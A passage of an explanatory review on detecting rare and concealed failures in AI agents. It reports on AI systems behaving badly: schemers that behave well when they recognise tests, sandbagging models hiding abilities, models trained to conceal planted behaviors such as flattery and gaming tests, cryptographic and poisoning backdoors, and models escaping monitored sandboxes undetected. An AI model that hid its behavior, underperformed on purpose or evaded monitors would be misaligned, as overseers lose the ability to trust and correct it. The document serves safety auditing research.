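Despite these results, Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that don't require finding an input that triggers the failure. A search can only count failures it finds, and some are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number that nobody knows how to reverse. No search could find an input that gives a particular hash, but anyone who understands what the model does can treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

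Their other main reason concerns repair. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. If the estimate comes from search, this amounts to training on the failures that the search found, which is already common practice and may leave other failures in place. Training against an estimate based on activations might also reduce failures that nobody has found. However, such an estimate doesn't give an engineer a failed run to reproduce.

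A more ambitious version would calculate the probability from the weights, without running the model on samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by working out how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Their method can outperform sampling, including for some rare events, but they apply it to simple networks with random weights. A trained network has much more structure to account for, including whatever would produce a dangerous behavior.

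### When search returns zero

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They replaced the loss with one that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, which let them score each method's estimates without adjusting them first. Both searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that made the model produce them.

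Parulekar and Liu also proposed applying multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. Their method measures progress as the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the target ties for the top score when this reaches zero. Each round keeps the best 40% of 2,000 activations and rebuilds the set from altered copies of them. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is roughly 10⁻⁹. Approaching the target gradually is easier with activations because they can change by any amount, while the smallest possible change to text is one whole token.

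They scored the methods twice, once with equal penalties for estimates that are too high or too low by the same factor, and once with heavier penalties for underestimates. Losses are comparable only within a column:

| Method | Equal penalties, 1 layer | Equal penalties, 4 layers | Underestimates cost more, 1 layer | Underestimates cost more, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings search | 456 | 380 | 312,000 | 279,000 |
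| Simpler search | 225 | 707 | 83,800 | 538,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 47 | 8 | 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 28 | 670 | 4,547 |

Both activation methods now beat both searches, which reverses the earlier result. The main reason is probably the penalty for zeros, and how much the searches lose by depends on the size of that penalty, which is a choice. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its estimates.

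The methods used different amounts of computing power. On the two-layer model, splitting used about 40 times as much arithmetic per estimate as the Metropolis–Hastings search, and the search might have found more triggering inputs if it had been given the same amount. Quadratic Logit Decomposition used about a twentieth as much as the search, not counting a set of activations that it reuses for every target, so its advantage can't be due to extra computing power.

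The better activation method depends on how harmful an underestimate would be. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate. Splitting's estimates are closer to the truth on average but vary more, and some are far too low. Suppose the invoice agent's true failure probability is 10⁻⁶, and one method estimates 10⁻⁵ and the other 10⁻⁷. If overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, both estimates have a loss of 2.96. Wu and Hilton's loss penalizes underestimates more, so the high estimate has a loss of 1.40 and the low one 6.70. A bank deciding whether to release the agent would probably prefer Quadratic Logit Decomposition because it tends to overestimate, while a team deciding which of a hundred faults to fix first might prefer splitting because it is less biased.

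Some of these differences are uncertain because the "true" probabilities are estimates. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48%. With two layers, the activation methods were nearly tied under equal penalties (51 for splitting and 54 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition). When Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain targets, splitting no longer consistently beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, though it still did better on the rarer of the remaining targets.

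Splitting also depends on an assumption about how often extreme activations occur. In a test on 12 targets from the hexadecimal distribution, the standard version underestimated the probability of one target by a factor of at least 1,000. A version that assumed activations follow a bell curve, which makes extreme values rarer, did so for 11 of the 12. Splitting may also reach activations that no text can produce, and so count failures that could never happen.

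### From single tokens to whole responses

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single bad token is an unrealistic failure, since a developer could block it. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a whole response has some property. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, sample from the copy, and weight each response by how much less likely it is under the original model. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. When the event was the presence of certain tokens, with a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training the copy is counted.

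Individual estimates could still be quite inaccurate. When each estimate used 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not one in a million from one in 5 million. Another method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, makes local changes to responses and keeps those that score well. It found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

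Training the copy requires a signal that rises before the failure occurs. Yang and colleagues note that many agent failures have no such natural signal. For example, an agent either deletes important data or does not. They suggest substituting a step that is necessary for the failure, such as issuing a delete command, even if the agent lacks permission to carry it out. For the invoice agent, the step could be paying without a completed account check. The substitute must cover every route to the failure. This one would miss payments sent to the wrong supplier because two suppliers have similar names, so the estimate would probably be too low.

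A model's internal states can also guide a search. *SCARCE* (2026) learns its splitting levels from the hidden states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that screens conversations for safety, and applies them to attacks that span several messages. Liu and colleagues use internal states to decide which half-finished responses to continue. Because both methods use internal states to search, their success would not be evidence for one approach over the other.

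### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A developer who has seen no failures can still learn from how close the model came to one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the bad behavior. It uses the highest probabilities in a small test to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

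Their method converts each elicitation probability P into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ is roughly a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

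Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, including some of only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must often have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

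Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quicker to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate each query's risk of a harmful response, then makes similar forecasts for unseen queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption that fails if an attacker adapts to the model.

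Such a forecast could also fail for the invoice agent. Its chance of misdirecting a payment is close to zero for almost every invoice but close to one when all three conditions hold. A thousand ordinary invoices would almost certainly include none that meet all three, and the ten highest scores might not show that the chance rises so sharply when they do.

### A trigger with no near misses

Guided search, splitting and forecasting all need something to change before the failure occurs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious developer can build a trigger for which nothing useful changes before the failure. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm wants to sell applicants a way to get any loan approved by changing a few digits of the application, without the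 bank finding out.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key uses it to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. The firm adds a check to the model that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model behaves normally.

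A dishonest supplier of the invoice agent could hide such a signature in the payment reference. The agent would reject a signature with one wrong digit just as it would a random one, so its behavior could not guide a search toward a valid signature. If a random string were valid with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a tester trying a billion strings a second would need about 10²² years on average to find a valid one. The failure probability on ordinary mail would be practically zero, but even an accurate estimate of it would not show that the agent was safe, because the supplier could trigger the failure at will.

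The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If this holds, no efficient black-box test can distinguish the altered model from the original, and even access to the weights doesn't help a tester find a triggering input. But the construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, so an inspector might notice it. This is the clearest theoretical case where inspection could succeed and search could not.

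The second construction is hidden even from an inspector with full access. It applies to a simple kind of network that classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂ · x + b₂)) + …

An honest developer chooses the vectors g at random and trains only the weights w. A malicious developer picks a secret vector k and chooses vectors g that look random but for which every g · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the classification. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honest one, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points, are hard to solve. Newer forms of encryption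 depend on the same assumption.

This result is narrower than the first. It covers a network with a single hidden layer and vectors g that training never changes, whereas developers train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also recover the secret k by subtracting one from the other. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness.

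These proofs show that neither testing nor inspection can certify every possible model from a developer the buyer does not trust. They imply much less about accidental faults, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a fault hidden behind a cryptographic check.

Some deliberate backdoors are also easier to recover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only add examples with false labels to the training data. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labeled examples could learn it the same way. This means the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. When the secret rule depended on one number in a list of 16, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs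 with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both did no better than chance. An attacker who wants a cryptographic trigger therefore needs another method, such as editing the model's weights directly.

This argument assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which are hard to get when failures are rare. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained them from the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together, much like the three invoice conditions. Piccolo, an existing white-box tool, searched for strings that made the planted response more likely, and the defender then tested inputs containing them. For triggers of three to eight strings, this took about three times as many examples as starting with the correct labels. With ten strings, most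 attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Piccolo's search used the exact response the attacker had planted, which most auditors would not know.

### A test that would settle the question

None of these experiments compares the two approaches on a full-size agent whose failures develop over many actions. A fair comparison would give both the same agent and the same computing budget, counting the compute used to train any predictors or tools for reading activations. It would also score every estimate as reported, including estimates of zero.

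The main obstacle to comparing the approaches is knowing the true failure probability. Plain sampling would take far too many runs to measure a one-in-a-million failure in a slow agent. Researchers could instead plant a fault like the invoice agent's and use a simulator to control how often its conditions occur, so they would know the failure probability in advance. Planted faults may be easier to detect in activations than natural ones, so the comparison should also include natural faults that are common enough to measure directly. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about a million runs.

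The faults should also differ in what changes as the agent approaches a failure. If the agent's log records each step toward the failure, a guided search should do well, and reading activations may add little. If the log stays the same but the activations change, methods that use activations should have their largest advantage. A signature trigger would defeat both guided search and activation-based methods, unless an inspector found the signature check in the weights. Faults that change only the activations matter most for choosing between the approaches, and researchers would need to find out how many natural failures are of this kind.

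## Which approach finds behaviors a model conceals

Testing can miss a rare failure because its trigger seldom occurs. It can also miss a concealed failure whose trigger is common, because the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. A tester with an unconvincing simulated inbox could therefore run the invoice agent for years without seeing a bad payment.

### How much a clean test proves

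Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* applies this worry to schemers, meaning badly misaligned models that deliberately try to defeat their developers' safety measures. Before releasing a model, a developer might search hard for inputs that make it do something very bad, and release it if nothing alarming turns up. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, asks how much such a result should reassure the developer. The answer depends on the Bayes factor:

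Bayes factor = P(clean result | not a schemer) / P(clean result | schemer).

Multiplying the odds before the test by this number gives the odds after it. In the essay's example, the developer wants to release 90% of the models that are not schemers and only 5% of those that are. This takes a Bayes factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18, or about 20. The developer starts with a 20% suspicion, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the model is not a schemer. A clean result then leaves the following doubt:

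| Bayes factor | Odds that the model is not a schemer | Remaining chance that it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 9 | 36 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 18 | 72 to 1 | 1.4% |

A method that is right 90% of the time, on both schemers and other models, has a Bayes factor of 9. Redwood Research thinks behavioral red-teaming might reach a factor of 2, but that reaching 10 would be difficult.

Testing can miss a schemer that holds back whenever it suspects that testers invented the situation. A schemer could also misbehave on a tiny, arbitrary fraction of occasions, which would work even if it could not tell tests from real use. Redwood Research estimates that a developer can probably test a model on about 0.1% as many inputs as it will meet after release. Suppose a model will handle a billion inputs and misbehaves on three in a billion. It has a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once after release,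 but a test of a million inputs has only a 0.3% chance of catching it. A clean test then has a Bayes factor of about 1.003, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. A model with only a few opportunities to do harm could not use this strategy, because it would have to let nearly all of them pass.

Search results are also hard to interpret because nobody knows how often a model that isn't scheming would do something suspicious. Models make inexplicable mistakes, and a thorough enough search can push almost any current model into bad behavior. If a search finds nothing, it may not have been thorough enough, and any terrible behavior it does find may come from a harmless model that the search confused.

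Redwood Research accepts that the same tests could give strong evidence that a model *is* scheming, for instance by catching a careless one. It recommends including them in a safety plan, but thinks a responsible developer in a hurry should put three times as much effort into other safeguards. The same arithmetic applies to internal checks, so a probe that clears 90% of harmless models and 10% of schemers also has a Bayes factor of only 9.

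### Whether current models can conceal

The argument depends on a model being able to recognize tests and hide what it is doing. Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, described earlier, is good evidence that a model can recognize tests.

The evidence on concealment is more mixed. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehavior from human reviewers, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, since incidents that left no evidence would probably go unrecorded. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found by the end of 2025, before this year's models were released, that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but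 it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI researchers had warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

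凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Previously tested models could only do this with problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out this way, the less its written reasoning reveals. Recent models are also better at leaving out content they are told to omit from their reasoning, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

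AISI also had models try to leave simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Because the researchers told the models what to attempt, these figures measure ability rather than inclination.

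### AuditBench

Nobody has a list of what released models conceal, so researchers compare methods on models in which they have planted hidden behaviors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular circumstances.

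The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behavior had supposedly appeared. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method showed the model answers that didn't reveal the behavior, given to questions that had previously drawn confessions. The harsher method also penalized the confessions. Each of the 14 behaviors therefore has four models, for a total of 56.

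Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, was the investigator. It could always chat with the target, and most versions of the test gave it one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge model decided that any of them described the planted behavior. It made 16 attempts on each of the 56 target models with each tool, so each success rate below comes from 896 attempts.

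Three of the black-box tools changed how the investigator sampled text from the target. In prefilling, the investigator wrote the start of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target wrote the user's next message. In text completion, the target continued a piece of text outside the chat format. Each tool also had an automated version, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results.

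| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Basic prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering the target toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect depended heavily on how the target had learned its behavior and how it had learned to hide it:

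| Planted with | Training against confession | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Harsher | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Harsher | −3.8 points |

Over all 56 models, these gains and losses nearly canceled out. Honesty steering accounted for much of the loss, and the other four tools averaged about 3 points better than chat alone. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering helped the most, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little.

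The success of the best black-box tool, automated text completion, also depended on how the models were trained. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behavior may write another such document when asked to continue a text. Black-box tools clearly did best on the easier models, but no tool worked well on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the harsher training. On that group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

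#### Two behaviors that chat missed

One planted behavior was skepticism toward AI regulation, which the target expressed only when discussing specific legislation. On the version trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the investigator found this behavior in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which also read the target's internals, and in 15 with either automated prefilling or automated text completion, which rely only on the target's outputs.

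Another behavior was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Chatting with the target rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. With automated user sampling, which has the target write a user's message, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The target often invented a user who claimed to work at Anthropic. This revealed the trigger to the investigator, which then compared how the target treated people from different companies.

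The white-box tools may have failed here because sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles all worked from the target's activations on 50 general questions. If none of these questions came from an Anthropic researcher, nothing in them would have prompted the target to represent its special treatment of such people, so the activations would have contained no sign of it for the tools to detect.

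#### Evidence that did not help

Some tools surfaced accurate evidence without improving the investigator's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often used its tools poorly or not at all. It never tried basic text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where that tool was available. When it used prefilling, it often made the target begin its response with words the target would probably have said anyway. The automated versions did better largely because they didn't rely on the investigator to use the tools well.

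Other tools distracted the investigator. With summaries of Petri audits, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these attempts it used the questions to follow up ideas from Petri. It became better at noticing when a target agreed with users' mistakes (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17) but worse at noticing when one withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Honesty steering was misleading because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

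Even when a tool produced relevant evidence, the investigator sometimes misinterpreted it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only satisfied the tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described a target that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, the investigator concluded that the target was flattering the user. A stronger investigator might make fewer of these errors, so AuditBench measures how well tools work for this investigator rather than how much information they provide.

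### Secret facts

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested how well auditors could extract a particular fact from a model. They trained models to keep the same three kinds of secret used in the tests of activation oracles: a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of an auditing tool.

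In ordinary conversations, white-box tools improved the guesses in most cases. They gave almost no benefit when applied to the original model, before it had learned any secret, which is good evidence that the tools were detecting the secret itself.

The results changed when the auditor asked for the secret directly. Prefilling the model's answer, or having the model write the user's side of the conversation, exposed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also beat guessing from the exchange alone on these two secrets, but by a smaller margin. Almost nothing exposed the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. The black-box methods worked noticeably better when the auditor asked for it in another language.

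Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without representing it internally. The activations in those exchanges therefore contained little about the secret for a tool to detect.

### Hidden abilities

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, is a different problem because the auditor is looking for something missing from the outputs. It matters when developers choose safeguards by measuring whether a model can do dangerous things. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. The blue team had to identify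 which models were sandbagging.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes for deception. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It gave each harmless model a probability of over 90% of sandbagging, though these probabilities were probably exaggerated because the rules required confident answers to win. The only model it recommended releasing, Cedar, was a sandbagger. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its deliberate mistakes looked like honest ones. One of the harmless models was an otherwise unmodified small model padded to look larger, and the blue team was suspicious because the model did worse than its apparent size suggested. This supports Redwood Research's point that nobody knows what a harmless model should look like.

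The probes gave the blue team good evidence that Cedar was sandbagging. Cedar's deception scores were clearly higher than normal across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also responded to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. The probes did not work on Oak, the other sandbagger. The team discovered this in advance by telling Oak to underperform and seeing that its deception scores did not rise.

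In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one harmless model but wrongly lowered its suspicion of Oak, and it finished with two correct judgments out of five. It had run out of time to train Oak on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers ran that training after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

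A harmless model can also improve with training, and one gained 10 points on a difficult science test. Training is therefore better for removing sandbagging than for proving it was there. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-controlled models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal. They had only ten models, five of them in a practice game, and one blue team, so they could not estimate how often any method would succeed.

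### Why the results differ

Outputs revealed the most when a model had to use the information it was concealing to produce them. For example, a model that has learned to assume its user is a woman uses that assumption when it completes a sentence about the user, and a model trained on documents about its behavior can write another such document. The outputs of a model that sandbags by imitating a weaker model reveal much less, because they are close to those of a model that conceals nothing.

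The models were also trained to resist different methods. In AuditBench they were trained to resist questions and prefilled answers, which makes the success of black-box tools there more impressive. In the sandbagging game, the red team could train its models to defeat black-box tests, but the rules forbade training them against white-box detectors. The probes that succeeded with Cedar were therefore tested under favorable conditions, and a malicious developer would not have to follow that rule.

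White-box tools shared another difficulty in these studies. They detect only what a model is computing at the time, so the auditor still has to search for an input that makes the model use what it conceals. A tool that could detect the invoice agent's intention to pay a fraudster might find nothing while the agent was processing genuine invoices. Reading internals can make the search easier if the relevant activity appears before any visible misbehavior. The earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues is consistent with this, since the tell-tale feature in its replication responded to many different signs of the hidden objective.

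On this evidence, an auditor looking for an unknown behavior should start by sampling the model's outputs in many different ways. Examining the model's internals is most useful when its outputs convincingly imitate those of a harmless model, but the evidence for this comes mainly from Cedar, and the people who had it did not act on it.

### Whether planted behaviors are a fair test

All of these comparisons assume that finding a planted behavior resembles finding one that arose by itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. For each of 33 models finetuned for narrow purposes, the researchers ran the model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. This difference often revealed the subject of the training.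 One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers that never mentioned them. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cats.

An investigator based on GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models when it had this white-box information and could send five prompts. Without the information, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit, learning to represent the training theme all the time because every example shared it. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. White-box tools may therefore do much better on planted behaviors than on a released model.

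Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft, where their white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The advantage shrank after they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. AuditBench's white-box tools also did best on models trained on documents, where such traces are likely. But traces can't be the whole explanation, because the tools did worse than chat on models trained on the same documents and then given the harsher training against confession.

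Narrow training can also make tools look less effective than they are. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that it often damages a model's general abilities. One published model had learned to answer only yes or no to questions about buying a car, and it gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. An auditor who questioned it would learn little, but only because the training had damaged its ability to converse. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability.

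This relationship does not always hold. In a new set of 163 models with planted medical biases, those with better general abilities showed clearer internal evidence of a racial bias but weaker internal evidence of a gender bias. All three white-box tools helped find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find. Wang and colleagues report correlations and do not claim that the damage caused the tools to fail.

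The two groups disagree about the remedy. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behavior. Adding just one unrelated text for every ten training texts reduced the traces substantially, though one model then learned its planted facts less well. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default, because it made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Their medical models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so adding chat data could do little to reduce them. The two groups may therefore disagree mainly about which models need the remedy. Wang and colleagues prefer to average the trained model's weights with the original's. In one case, this restored much of the lost medical accuracy, and the bias stayed at full strength as long as the trained model made up at least 80% of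 the average.

Neither remedy gives a model with a planted behavior a reason to hide it. Its developers trained it directly to conceal the behavior, so it doesn't need to plan, and its written reasoning may contain no plan for an auditor to find. Taylor and colleagues think a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about its strategy, or harder, because it could adapt to whatever the auditor tried.

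## What counts as an explanation of a failure

An explanation of why an agent misbehaved can identify the conditions that trigger the failure, the feature of the situation that changed the agent's behavior, the mechanism inside the network, or the training data that produced that mechanism. Each kind of explanation supports a different repair, so a company may have one and still lack the one it needs.

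### Four explanations of one payment

Suppose the invoice agent has paid a fraudster and the company investigates. The details below are invented, but all four explanations could be true of the same payment:

| Kind of explanation | What the company learns | Repair it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering conditions | The agent misdirects a payment when the invoice is a forgery, the register is silent and the bill is due that day | Hold every same-day payment that the register has not confirmed |
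| Feature that made the difference | The silent register returned an empty reply instead of a message that the account was unverified | Make the register return an explicit warning |
| Internal mechanism | Close to a deadline, the network represents an account as approved if no objection arrives | Retrain the model and test every other check that can time out |
| Training data | In many training tasks, tools that returned nothing had succeeded, and runs that carried on without waiting earned more reward | Correct those tasks before training the next model |

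The company can install the hold without knowing why the agent fails. The hold would stop about one invoice in 10,000, or one every ten days at a company that receives 1,000 a day, and 99 of every 100 stopped invoices would be genuine. But it does not protect the agent's other checks.

An explicit warning also takes little work, but the company would have to add one to each tool. Its success would not reveal the mechanism either. The warning might work because the network no longer treats the lack of a warning as approval, or because a strong warning outweighs the deadline. An account of the mechanism covers cases that nobody has tested, as the persona features did for models trained on bad advice. An account of the training data helps the developer avoid the same fault in later models, but it doesn't help with the current model until somebody retrains it.

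### Failure descriptions that people can read

A search program can directly produce a description of the triggering conditions. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for descriptions that fit many crashes rather than individual crashes. Each description is a formula in temporal logic, such as "the oncoming car accelerates hard throughout the first 0.36 seconds".

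The program starts with 1,000 random formulas. For each one, it simulates runs that satisfy the formula and calculates

score = the average of p(x) over those runs, counting a run as zero if it does not end in a crash,

where p(x) is the likelihood of the disturbances x in real traffic. A formula scores well if most of the runs it describes end in a crash and those runs are fairly likely. The program keeps the better formulas, exchanges parts between them and changes other parts at random, for 30 generations. Random runs would seldom satisfy a strict formula, so the program converts each formula into limits on the disturbances and samples only within those limits.

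In one set of tests, the test car turned left across the path of an oncoming car. For one starting position, the best formula had the oncoming car switch on its turn signal at the start and then drive straight. The test car predicted that it would turn, pulled out and caused a collision. About 99% of the runs that fit this formula ended in a crash. For a second starting position, the formula was the hard acceleration quoted above, and 96.8% of matching runs crashed, compared with 0.8% of runs from an importance-sampling baseline. For a third, the figures were 16.4% and 0.18%. These rates exclude the runs that the program used to find each formula, so they are evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but not that the search needs few runs.

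An engineer could act on the turn-signal formula by making the car wait until oncoming traffic slows down. But Corso and Kochenderfer could explain why the signal mattered only because the test car followed explicit rules, which used turn signals to predict what other cars would do. If a neural network had been driving, the same formula would not have shown why the signal mattered.

A readable formula can also explain very little. In a crosswalk test, every run that fit the best formula ended in a collision, but the formula specified only the pedestrian's acceleration, at 0.019 and −0.026 meters per second squared in the two directions. These values describe a person walking at a nearly steady speed and don't explain why the car failed to stop. For language models, the query categories that abstractive red-teaming finds serve a similar purpose to these formulas, but are written in ordinary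 words.

### Changing one thing and running the test again

A description of the conditions for a failure may include details that don't matter. To find out which ones do, a tester can change one detail of a failing case and run it again. This works even for rare failures. The invoice agent fails on only one ordinary invoice in a million, but once the company has saved a failing case, it can rerun that case in a simulator as often as it likes. At ten cents a run, thirty runs with a later due date would cost $3.

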